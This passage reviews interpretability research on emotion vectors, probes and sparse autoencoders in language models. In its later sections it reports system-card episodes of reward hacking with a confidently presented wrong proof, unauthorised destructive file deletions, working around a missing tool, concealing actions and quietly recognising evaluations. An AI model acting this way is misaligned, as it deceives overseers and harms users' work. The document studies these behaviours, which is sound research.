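High scores can be misleading for both methods. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign words to 45 grammatical categories, such as noun and verb. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random category and trained the same probes on those labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising words. They define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the grammatical categories minus its accuracy on the random ones.

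| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network did almost as well on the nonsense task as on the grammar task, so its high accuracy was poor evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer, but the control showed that they were more selective on the second. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still recommends this kind of control.

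Emotion vectors are simple averages, which leaves them little room to memorise their examples. Hollowell's test, in which vectors from half the story topics matched those from the other half, also suggests that they haven't. But a vector can pass these tests even if its label combines two things the model represents separately. Suppose somebody invented the emotion "blick", defined it as either fear or pride, and averaged stories about both. The vector would respond to new stories about frightened people and about proud people, whatever the topic, and it would clearly beat a vector for random labels. A control task can detect memorisation, but it would miss this problem. It also can't show that the model uses the information, which requires an intervention such as steering.

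*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* provides the equivalent control for SAEs by comparing trained models with random ones. Automatic labels often scored about as well on the random models as on the trained ones. A random network still gives each word its own consistent pattern, so an SAE can find features for particular words. When the experimenters gave a word a new random pattern each time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

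However, the features from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, and they didn't become more abstract in deeper layers as features from trained models did. A feature that responds to "afraid" and "fear" could therefore come from an untrained network. A response to frightening scenes with no emotion words would be better evidence, and *Whether, Not Which* (2026) used such scenes to test emotion probes.

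Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. Across their tests, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 against 0.90 for normal SAEs on how well automatic labels fitted, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's answers. One feature in the restricted SAEs was labelled "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". That label may fit, but an SAE evidently doesn't have to find one of the model's own directions to produce a feature with a fitting label.

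Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions to count how many an SAE recovered. When some directions were much more common than others, as some concepts are in real text, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent, and the best recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common, although the SAEs accounted for 71 percent of the variance. The figure for a real language model could be higher or lower, because the artificial directions occurred independently and real concepts don't. But the result is a serious problem for anyone who hopes an SAE will supply a neutral list of emotions. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method.

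### Newer methods and the return of labels

Some results from 2026 are more favourable to SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose SAE features by comparing their activity with the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". Steering with these features worked almost as well as a standard method of retraining the model, though asking for the topic in the prompt still worked better. The improvement came from human labels, and the procedure ignored any tag with fewer than 50 posts, so rare concepts were again excluded.

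In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found that both probes and SAEs did badly in artificial tests on combinations of concepts missing from the training examples, even when each concept had appeared in other combinations. An equivalent case with emotions would be training on examples that combine compassion with love, and love with sadness, but never compassion with sadness. The SAEs had learned substantially wrong directions. A method given the correct directions, which inferred the concepts present in each example afresh, succeeded almost perfectly. If emotions behave like this, a blend such as *fago* could be hard to read even when the model represents each of its parts.

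They also give a rough calculation of how many dimensions a model needs. If it can represent a million concepts and 100 are present at once, a nonlinear method can recover them from about 920 dimensions, but a linear probe needs about 20,000. Gemma 2 27B has 4,608. An emotion could therefore be present and recoverable in principle even though no linear probe detects it reliably.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues' alternative did better than a common type of SAE on all eight labelled datasets they tried with Gemma 2 2B. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes another unsupervised method and tests it on the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. These are reasonable ways to show that a method works, but if researchers keep whichever unsupervised method best recovers familiar categories, they may favour methods that divide a model's activity into English categories.

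### Which errors each method risks

| Error | Probes built from words | SAEs | Check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | States outside the span of the list | Rare states | Use each method to look for what the other missed | Reading candidate features and writing new stories |
| Distortion | One vector for several states that share a word | Boundaries that change between training runs | Test subtypes separately and retrain the SAE | Stories for each subtype and computing time |
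| Misnaming | A name chosen before the search | A name chosen from the strongest examples | Write texts that separate rival explanations | Thinking of the rivals |

To look for omissions from the word list, researchers could take every SAE feature for a Gemma 2 model and measure how much of its direction lies within the span of the 171 emotion vectors. This takes only arithmetic, but most features would lie largely outside the span because they concern code, grammar or geography, so researchers would also have to find out which ones affect how the model treats people. The search might turn up features like Templeton's "I'm fine" feature.

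The reverse check starts with a state somebody can describe, such as *grima*. Researchers could write stories about it and train an ordinary probe on them. If the probe recognises new stories but no small group of SAE features does, the SAE has probably missed the state, or the probe has combined several states. Smith and colleagues used this design to study harmful intent, with about 4,000 training prompts.

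Detecting distortion requires a different test. Researchers could build one vector from stories about rotten food and another from stories about betrayal, then measure how well each identifies the other's stories. If "disgusted" names one state in the model, each vector should work almost as well on the other set as on its own. Some loss is likely whenever the subject changes, so researchers could run the same test on fear of dogs and fear of exams for comparison. The test is easy to run, but somebody has to suspect the division first. An SAE with separate features for contamination and betrayal could give them a reason to.

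An SAE's own boundaries need checking too, because its features can depend on the random starting point of training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in that starting point. When the SAEs had about 131,000 features and were trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when computing is limited, features from different runs can match hardly better than chance even after the reconstruction error has stopped improving. An emotion feature that reappears in several runs is therefore more credible than one that appears once. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor for each SAE, so ten runs would take five days for a small model and far longer for a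 large one. Even complete agreement between runs could reflect the mostly English text they all learned from.

Misnaming affects both methods about equally. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with a score of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature distinguished ChatGPT's writing from people's with a score of 0.82, but it was mostly active on punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop.

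*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* proposes a check that would suit emotion vectors. The researchers insert words associated with a supposed reasoning feature into text that contains no reasoning, and also construct counterexamples to the feature's label. Someone testing the "nervous" vector could put sweaty palms and jeans into a story about a contented gardener, since those details recur in Claude's stories about nervous people. To test whether the "paranoid" vector tracks suspicion or repeated checking, they could compare a suspicious character who never checks anything with a cheerful proofreader who checks everything twice. Further pairs could be based on Peiris's proposal that emotion vectors partly track situations. A few dozen texts would be enough for a first test, but the test can rule out only explanations that somebody has thought of.

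### Accuracy and the choice of labels

Labelled probes are the better choice for monitoring an emotion that researchers have already defined. But their higher accuracy can't show that the definition was right, because accuracy on these tests measures agreement with the people who wrote the labels. For example, the happiness task counts the tweet "is noow calmmm eating polvoron .. yuumm" (polvoron is a crumbly sweet) as a negative example. A probe scores better on this tweet if it separates quiet contentment from happiness, but that score doesn't show whether Gemma itself separates them.

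A small example makes the problem exact. Suppose that a model represents revulsion at rotten food as (1, 0), revulsion at betrayal as (0, 1) and everything else as (0, 0). A test set has 50 texts about food and 50 about betrayal, all with the label "disgust", and 100 other texts. A probe along (1, 1) gives every disgust text a score of 1 and every other text 0, so its AUC is perfect. An SAE that has found the two real directions does worse if the test allows only one feature. The food feature ranks half of the disgust texts above the others and ties on the rest, for an AUC of

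0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

The probe that merged the two states would score higher on this test than the SAE that separated them. If the test allowed two features, both methods would score 1. A probe can therefore score perfectly on a category the model doesn't have. But this doesn't explain why the SAEs that Kantamneni and colleagues tested did worse, because those could combine up to 128 features.

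Selecting emotions by accuracy can completely hide differences between how a model and human annotators divide them. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber started with 27 English emotion labels and kept those for which a model had classified at least 100 comments correctly. That left 20 emotions for Gemma 2 9B and 16 for Mistral 7B. They needed enough examples to analyse, and some labels were probably just rare. But if a model divided an emotion differently from the annotators, its answers would often have counted as errors, and the filter could have removed the category that would have revealed the difference. Reichman and colleagues make the general point that "classification accuracy is not equivalent to interpretability."

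Kantamneni and colleagues found errors in the labels of one of their datasets, a well-known collection of sentences that people had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. A single SAE feature scored only 0.76, but many of the sentences on which it differed from the labels were in fact ungrammatical. The researchers had three language models classify 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the original label for 25 percent of them. On those disputed sentences, the feature matched the majority more often than the ordinary probe did. The ordinary probe had presumably learned some of the annotators' mistakes, although it could also help find mislabelled sentences.

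A second panel could correct the first on English grammar because the rules are fairly settled. With "disgust", a second panel of English speakers would use the same word as the first, and language models trained mostly on English might too. Deciding whether a model has one disgust state or two requires evidence that doesn't depend on the word, such as whether the model behaves differently in response to rotten meat and betrayal.

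## Whether emotion words are the right categories for model states

Even if researchers used a list that included *amae* and *grima* and divided disgust correctly, they would still be assuming that a model organises this part of its activity by emotion. Peiris doubts this. She bases her argument on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a long report on the model's capabilities and safety tests that Anthropic published in April 2026.

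Peiris compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the model has functional emotions, and a representation such as "desperate" helps to cause its behaviour. Under the second, the behaviour is caused by representations of the model's situation, such as how few options remain, how likely it is that somebody is watching, and whether it could reverse an action. The emotion vectors would only reflect these representations, because people describe such situations in emotional language.

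A small example shows why the usual method can't distinguish the two. Suppose that a model represented no emotions at all, only three facts about a character's situation, and that the stories for three emotions had these averages:

| Stories | Few options | Being watched | Permanent consequences | Vector after subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| desperate | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | (0.4, −0.2, 0) |
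| calm | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | (−0.4, −0.2, 0) |
| guilty | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | (0, 0.4, 0) |

All three would pass as emotion vectors, because they would respond to new stories about the right emotion, "desperate" and "calm" would have a cosine of −0.6, and steering towards "desperate" would make the model act as if it were running out of options. But none of the vectors would capture the third fact, because the stories don't differ in it on average, so the model could be about to do something irreversible without any of the scores changing.

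Sofroniew and colleagues accept that details of the story settings may have affected their vectors. They also don't claim that emotion concepts have a special status, and they expect a similar method to find vectors for hunger or fatigue. Peiris thinks the problem would remain with different stories, because any method that starts from human emotion categories will recover whatever correlates with them.

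### Preferred tasks and destructive actions

Peiris also cites system card figures on the tasks that models prefer. The emotion probes' activity on preferred tasks correlated with arousal at 0.35 to 0.43, depending on the model, but with valence at only −0.14 to 0.22. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the probes were tracking heightened engagement rather than pleasure. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, a vector's link with preference depended largely on how pleasant its emotion was. The choice of tasks may explain the difference. Sonnet's list included defrauding the elderly, and valence would predict preferences less well on a list with fewer repugnant activities. The engagement finding also doesn't clearly favour situations over emotions as categories, since emotions differ in arousal too.

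An experiment on destructive actions had a more surprising result. Anthropic's researchers collected real coding sessions in which Claude had done something hard to reverse without permission, such as deleting files the user hadn't mentioned. They cut each transcript just before the action and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue from there while they steered it. Steering with pleasant emotion vectors, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made the model deliberate less often and take more destructive actions. Steering with frustration or paranoia did the opposite, as did steering with vectors for character traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious".

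The same pattern appeared without steering. Pleasant emotion vectors were more active before a destructive action than before a pause to think in a similar transcript. Anthropic suggests that unpleasant emotions make the model stop and consider the risks, much as people in a bad mood tend to ruminate. Peiris objects that perfectionism is a trait and paranoia an emotional state, yet both had the same effect. She thinks both probably move the model into a careful, risk-aware context.

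A shared effect is weak evidence of a shared cause. Researchers could test Peiris's explanation by removing from the "paranoid" vector whatever it has in common with "cautious", then steering with the rest. If the effect disappeared, the shared part would be responsible. Valence isn't certain to be the cause either, because the emotions Anthropic names also differ in arousal. "Peaceful" and "relaxed" are low in arousal, while frustration and paranoia are high. Steering with "ecstatic" and "gloomy" would help separate the effects of valence and arousal.

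### "Desperate", "calm" and reward hacking

Peiris describes an episode of reward hacking (getting credit for a task without really doing it) from the system card, in which Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" score rose during its honest attempts and fell when it settled on the trick of setting the free variables to zero. The score spiked again when the model doubted the trick. Then "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it confidently presented a wrong proof.

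Peiris argues that the model's satisfaction with a wrong proof is hard to explain as an emotion, because the model had achieved nothing, and easier to explain if the vectors were tracking a change in the model's situation, from being stuck to having a way forward. But people are often satisfied with wrong answers, because their feelings depend on how they judge their situation, not on whether they are right. The episode shows that the vectors follow the model's assessment, which both hypotheses predict.

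Peiris also sees a conflict between the two sets of results, since unpleasant emotions seem to prevent destructive actions while desperation precedes reward hacking. A believer in functional emotions could reply that unpleasant emotions have different effects on people too, since fear often makes people cautious and desperation makes them take risks. Peiris answers that this makes the hypothesis hard to falsify. She is right if researchers choose the emotion after seeing the behaviour, but they could instead predict the effects in advance. Those predictions would require the model to distinguish desperation from fear, and such fine distinctions are the least reliable part of the research on emotion vectors.

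Sofroniew and colleagues had already steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with these vectors. Peiris reports that steering towards "desperate" increased reward hacking, although nothing in Claude's output looked distressed. Steering away from "calm" also increased it, but Claude wrote in capital letters, interrupted itself and said it intended to cheat. Peiris argues that if desperation caused the cheating, steering towards "desperate" should have made the output look more desperate.

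That doesn't follow for people, since a gambler can bet the last of the rent money without showing any emotion. The result is still a problem for the simplest version of functional emotions, in which one vector controls both how the model sounds and what it does. Peiris later describes the "desperate" result as a change in tone without a change in behaviour, though she had earlier reported a change in behaviour without a change in tone. The mistake matters because she uses it to suggest that steering a model towards calm might change only its tone. In the results she cites, steering away from "calm" changed both tone and behaviour.

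Another case fits her hypothesis better. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that when the "desperate" vector activated in response to Claude's shrinking token budget, Claude wrote that it should be efficient and carried on with the remaining tasks. The label "short of resources" fits both this episode and the attempts to cheat without suggesting, as "desperate" does, that something has gone wrong.

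### Whether situations and emotions can be separated

Steering experiments, the usual defence of emotion vectors, show that a direction affects the model's behaviour but not what the direction represents. In the example with three situational facts, steering towards "desperate" would change behaviour even though the model had no representation of desperation.

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* reports a related test in two small Qwen models. The experimenters removed eight emotion directions from the models' activations and then had the models judge whether tweets were positive or negative. In the smaller model, this lowered accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than removing random directions did, and in the larger one by 1.10 points more. On a second dataset, the extra losses were only 0.66 and 0.57 points and weren't statistically significant. The experimenters conclude that their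 results don't establish a uniquely emotional mechanism. Random directions are also an easy standard to beat, and a fairer comparison would use directions for situations, such as winning or losing something.

Situation and emotion may not be competing explanations, though. According to appraisal theories, which are influential in psychology, an emotion is partly a judgement about one's circumstances. Fear includes the judgement that something is a threat, and desperation includes the judgement that few ways out remain. On this view, a representation of narrowing options when a lot is at stake would be part of desperation, not just something that accompanies it.

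Researchers could still try to separate the two with stories. A chess player in a lost endgame may have few options and be perfectly calm, while a student with a whole evening left to finish an essay may be desperate. Suppose the average "desperate" scores for four kinds of story were these:

| | Desperate character | Calm character |
|---|---|---|
| Few options | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Many options | 0.3 | 0.1 |

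If having few options raised the score by 0.6 whatever the character felt, and the character's desperation raised it by only 0.2, "few options" would be a better name for the vector than "desperate". If the effects were reversed, "desperate" would be the better name.

The stories would be hard to write, since the student is probably desperate only because the evening seems too short. The writers would have to vary both the facts and what the character believes about them. They would also have to allow for the model's judgement, which can differ from both, as it did for the Tylenol user who felt great.

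In people, psychologists can measure other parts of an emotion, such as heart rate, facial expression and the urge to run away. A language model has no body, so little is left besides its assessment of the situation and how that assessment affects its behaviour. Anyone who accepts appraisal theory could reasonably call that combination a functional emotion, and part of the disagreement with Peiris would then be about words.

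The remaining question is how the model groups its assessments. An assessment such as "few options" might contribute to the vectors for "desperate", "trapped" and "stuck", but also be used in unemotional text about chess problems and tax forms. A handful of such assessments could combine to produce all 171 vectors. That would fit the finding that Gemma's vectors effectively use fewer than ten dimensions, but a word list with many near-synonyms could also produce that result.

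### Using two kinds of probe on the same episodes

Peiris proposes to test her hypotheses by applying emotion probes and SAE features to the same episodes. The system card also describes episodes in which the model concealed what it had done, but Anthropic reports only SAE features for these, not emotion scores. The emotional interpretation would gain support if the emotion probes and the concealment features rose and fell together. If the probes barely changed while the concealment features were strongly active, the emotion vectors would be failing to capture something important.

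She suggests the reverse for reward hacking, where Anthropic reports emotion scores but no SAE features. If features for reward hacking became active before "desperate" or at the same time, she would conclude that desperation accompanies the hack without causing it. But desperation could still contribute to the hack even if it didn't come first, just as a driver who sees a child in the road before feeling frightened may brake harder because of the fright. Only intervening on "desperate" while leaving the other features alone could settle its role.

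Flat emotion scores would be ambiguous too. The 171 vectors largely miss anger that Claude is hiding, so flat scores might mean that something was missing from the stories, not that emotions are the wrong categories. Flat scores also wouldn't show that situations explain the other episodes, where the emotion vectors did respond.

It isn't clear whether anyone has run the comparison Peiris proposes. She points out that Anthropic may already have the results, since its researchers used both tools on Mythos Preview's answers to questions about itself. They wrote 450 questions on subjects such as shutdown, memory and the end of a conversation. For each answer, they compared the emotion probes' readings with another model's rating of the emotion expressed in the text. The correlations ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence.

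In one answer, Mythos Preview described something that worked like resistance but wasn't exactly distress, "more like trying to hold a shape my thinking doesn't naturally take". The rater saw little sign of distress and gave the answer 1.2 out of 10, but the probes for depression-related concepts were two standard deviations above their average. The probes may have detected a state that the answer understated, or responded to the word "distress", or to a state for which "depression" is the nearest label on the list.

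SAE features, including ones labelled "fake smiles" and "hidden struggle", were also active in some of the answers. Anthropic cautions that these features may just reflect the subject of the text. For instance, the "hidden struggle" feature was active when the model wrote about not wanting to perform emotions it didn't feel.

Peiris also suggests measuring the angle between each emotion vector and the SAE features that were active during concealment, which would take only arithmetic. Anthropic did this for an SAE feature for "unsafe and risky code". The ten nearest emotions were all unpleasant and high in arousal, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each with a cosine of 0.13.

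A cosine of 0.13 means a single emotion vector accounts for less than 2 percent of the feature's squared length. Random directions in a space as large as Gemma 2 27B's rarely have a cosine above 0.05, so the resemblance is probably real but slight. The share of the feature that lies in the span of all 171 vectors would be more informative, because many small overlaps can add up.

All of these comparisons treat SAE features as a neutral reference, but SAE features can also have emotional labels. In one training episode, Mythos Preview had to delete some files but lacked a tool for deleting them because of a bug, so it decided to empty them instead. While it considered this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model represented the workaround as morally wrong. Peiris's situational reading would be that the model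 represented getting around a restriction.

### Axes derived from reward

Another approach is to leave emotion words out of the search. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained language models to move through mazes made of emoji. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards or penalties for what it does. Reaching a triangular ruler earned a reward, reaching a card index earned a penalty, and a receipt was neutral. They chose emoji with no obvious emotional associations, and their results held when they changed which emoji brought the reward.

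They then averaged the models' activations for moves that led to each kind of tile. If *r*, *p* and *n* are the averages for reward, penalty and neutral, the two vectors are

*v*(reward) = *r* − (*p* + *n*) / 2

*v*(penalty) = *p* − (*r* + *n*) / 2

The vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. This result is informative only because the experiment included a neutral tile, without which the vectors would have been exact opposites by construction. If the three averages had formed an equilateral triangle, for example, the cosine would have been only −0.5. The result suggests that the models represent reward and penalty as two ends of one scale, with neutral somewhere in between.

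The axis also affected behaviour unrelated to mazes. The penalty vector made words about failure and impossibility more likely. Steering with it made the models describe themselves more negatively, refuse more requests, express more uncertainty and repeatedly recheck their work. The reward vector had the opposite effects. The axis also distinguished right from wrong answers in mathematics and general knowledge, even among answers given with similar confidence. The vectors worked in models that had not been trained on mazes, so Han and colleagues conclude that training used an axis that already existed. They call it functional welfare, meaning an estimate of how well things are going relative to the model's goals.

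Valence accounts for about 95 percent of the variation in where emotion concepts fall along this axis (R² = 0.948). The mazes contained no emotion words and no stories about people, so this is the best evidence so far that valence isn't an artefact of the English list. The result is also relevant to whether the model has anything like affect, since the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports broad agreement that valence is the defining feature of emotions, moods and similar states.

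The experiment can't support the finer categories. Once their common average is subtracted, the three averages span at most two dimensions, and one dimension accounted for most of the variation. Fear, grief and disgust are all unpleasant, so an axis that follows valence this closely must give them similar scores. A maze with one kind of reward has no equivalent of the difference between losing a friend and eating something rotten. Separating these emotions would require several kinds of bad outcome, such as a sudden danger, a permanent loss and a broken rule, each with its own neutral comparison.

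The axis doesn't show which of Peiris's hypotheses is right either, because "going badly relative to one's goals" describes a situation but is also roughly what appraisal theorists think unpleasant emotions have in common. The behavioural results in *AI Wellbeing* also concern good and bad, not particular emotions. Several measures of what is good or bad for a model agreed more closely as models grew, and models tried to end the bad experiences when they could.

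### Confidence or composure

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, started from feedback instead of training a model with rewards. (Kauvar and Lindsey also worked on the emotion vectors.) The team had Claude write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. In the first new paragraph after the player discovers the rule, the text satisfies it at some point, for example when the dash appears. The researchers ran these conversations through Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and defined the axis as

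*v*(value) = mean activation after that point − mean activation before it

The axis distinguished text before that point from text after it, with an AUC above 0.95, on rules that weren't used to build it. But text after the point always comes later in the paragraph, so the axis could partly measure position, and testing it on new rules wouldn't reveal this. The results on other tasks are more convincing. In solutions to competition mathematics problems, the value score was lower when Qwen backtracked with phrases like "Wait", and it dropped just before the backtracking began. Steering towards low value caused more backtracking, and steering towards high value suppressed it. Correct code scored higher than the same code with its lines shuffled, though the difference was smaller when correct code was compared with code containing ordinary bugs.

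Jiang and colleagues interpret the value axis as the model's estimate of whether its current approach will succeed. If so, the "unsettled", "paranoid" and "hysterical" vectors may activate when Claude keeps rechecking an answer simply because the model estimates that the answer is probably wrong. Researchers could test this by finding the value axis and the emotion vectors in the same model, then removing the value axis from the emotion vectors. If the "paranoid" vector then stopped responding to repeated checking but still responded to suspicious characters in stories, its name would accurately describe only its response to the stories.

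"Value" is also a name chosen before the search, taken from reinforcement learning. Among 55,000 prompts from a public chatbot site, the lowest-scoring included "is Taiwan China?" and the highest-scoring included requests to extract figures from a passage in a fixed format. Jiang and colleagues interpret low and high scores as low and high confidence, but caution about politics would explain the Taiwan prompt's score equally well. They acknowledge that there are many reasonable ways to build such an axis and that theirs may include quirks of the guessing game.

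### Describing activations in sentences

Anthropic also uses activation verbalisers, tools that turn an activation into a short English description. They don't need a list of concepts, and a sentence can express something that has no single English word, such as *amae*.

Emotion words would miss a state described in the system card, in which a model takes a conversation for an evaluation. Anthropic's researchers used a verbaliser to describe Mythos Preview's activations just before its replies in automated tests of its behaviour, leaving out conversations that mentioned being a test. About 7.6 percent of the replies showed some sign that the model took the conversation for an evaluation, though it usually didn't say so, and another 9.4 percent were ambiguous. In one conversation, the model had instructions to work sponsors' products into cooking advice without disclosing the sponsorship,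 and one description of its activations was "Evaluating an assistant's authenticity." In ordinary coding sessions, such signs appeared in only seven of about 2,700 replies.

Recognising a test is a judgement about a situation, and one that Peiris's hypothesis would lead researchers to look for. But the researchers also built a vector for test recognition from pairs of prompts, one describing a test and one not, and the vector's scores agreed only weakly with the verbaliser's descriptions. They found the vector noisy and put more trust in cases that both methods flagged. A fluent sentence from the verbaliser can easily look more reliable than a noisy score, even when it adds details that the activation doesn't contain.

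English can also limit the descriptions a verbaliser produces. A verbaliser trained mainly on English text would probably produce a common description, such as "feels safe with a friend", rather than an unusual one. Researchers could check this by giving it activations from Japanese stories about *amae* and from stories about ordinary dependence. If Japanese readers couldn't match the descriptions to the stories, either the verbaliser lost the distinction or the model never represented it.

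### New words for model concepts

Hewitt and colleagues, who objected to the name "sentiment neuron", propose inventing words for concepts that people and models don't share. To teach a model a new word, researchers add it to the model's vocabulary and train only that word's vector on examples until the word produces the intended behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated this with one word that controls the length of answers and another that makes answers more varied. They think a useful new word should be specific enough to be informative but general enough to reuse.

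The same technique could name an emotion-like direction that fits no existing word. Researchers would collect responses that strongly activate the direction, train a new word on them, and test whether the word activates the direction in unrelated conversations. Without that test, they would know only that the word reproduces a style of writing. They would still have to explain the word to other people, most likely in English. The model's own synonyms might not help, as "lack" didn't help with Gemma's invented word.

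Another proposal would keep the existing emotion vectors but rename them where the human word seems misleading. "Desperate" would become *protenus*, Latin for "onward", when the vector accompanies pursuing a goal under severe constraints. "Calm" would become an "inhibitor" when it prevents extreme behaviour. The argument is that desperation makes people think less clearly, whereas Claude's reasoning stayed orderly when steered with the "desperate" vector. An obscure word is also said to have fewer human associations.

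Using both "desperate" and *protenus* assumes that there are two states, although the same vector responds in both settings. Researchers could apply the test suggested for disgust by deriving one vector from stories about desperate people and another from sessions in which a model runs short of time or tokens. If the two vectors are interchangeable, "desperate" at least indicates where the vector came from. If they aren't, the second state needs its own name, and "short of options" would be easier to understand and to prove wrong than a Latin word.
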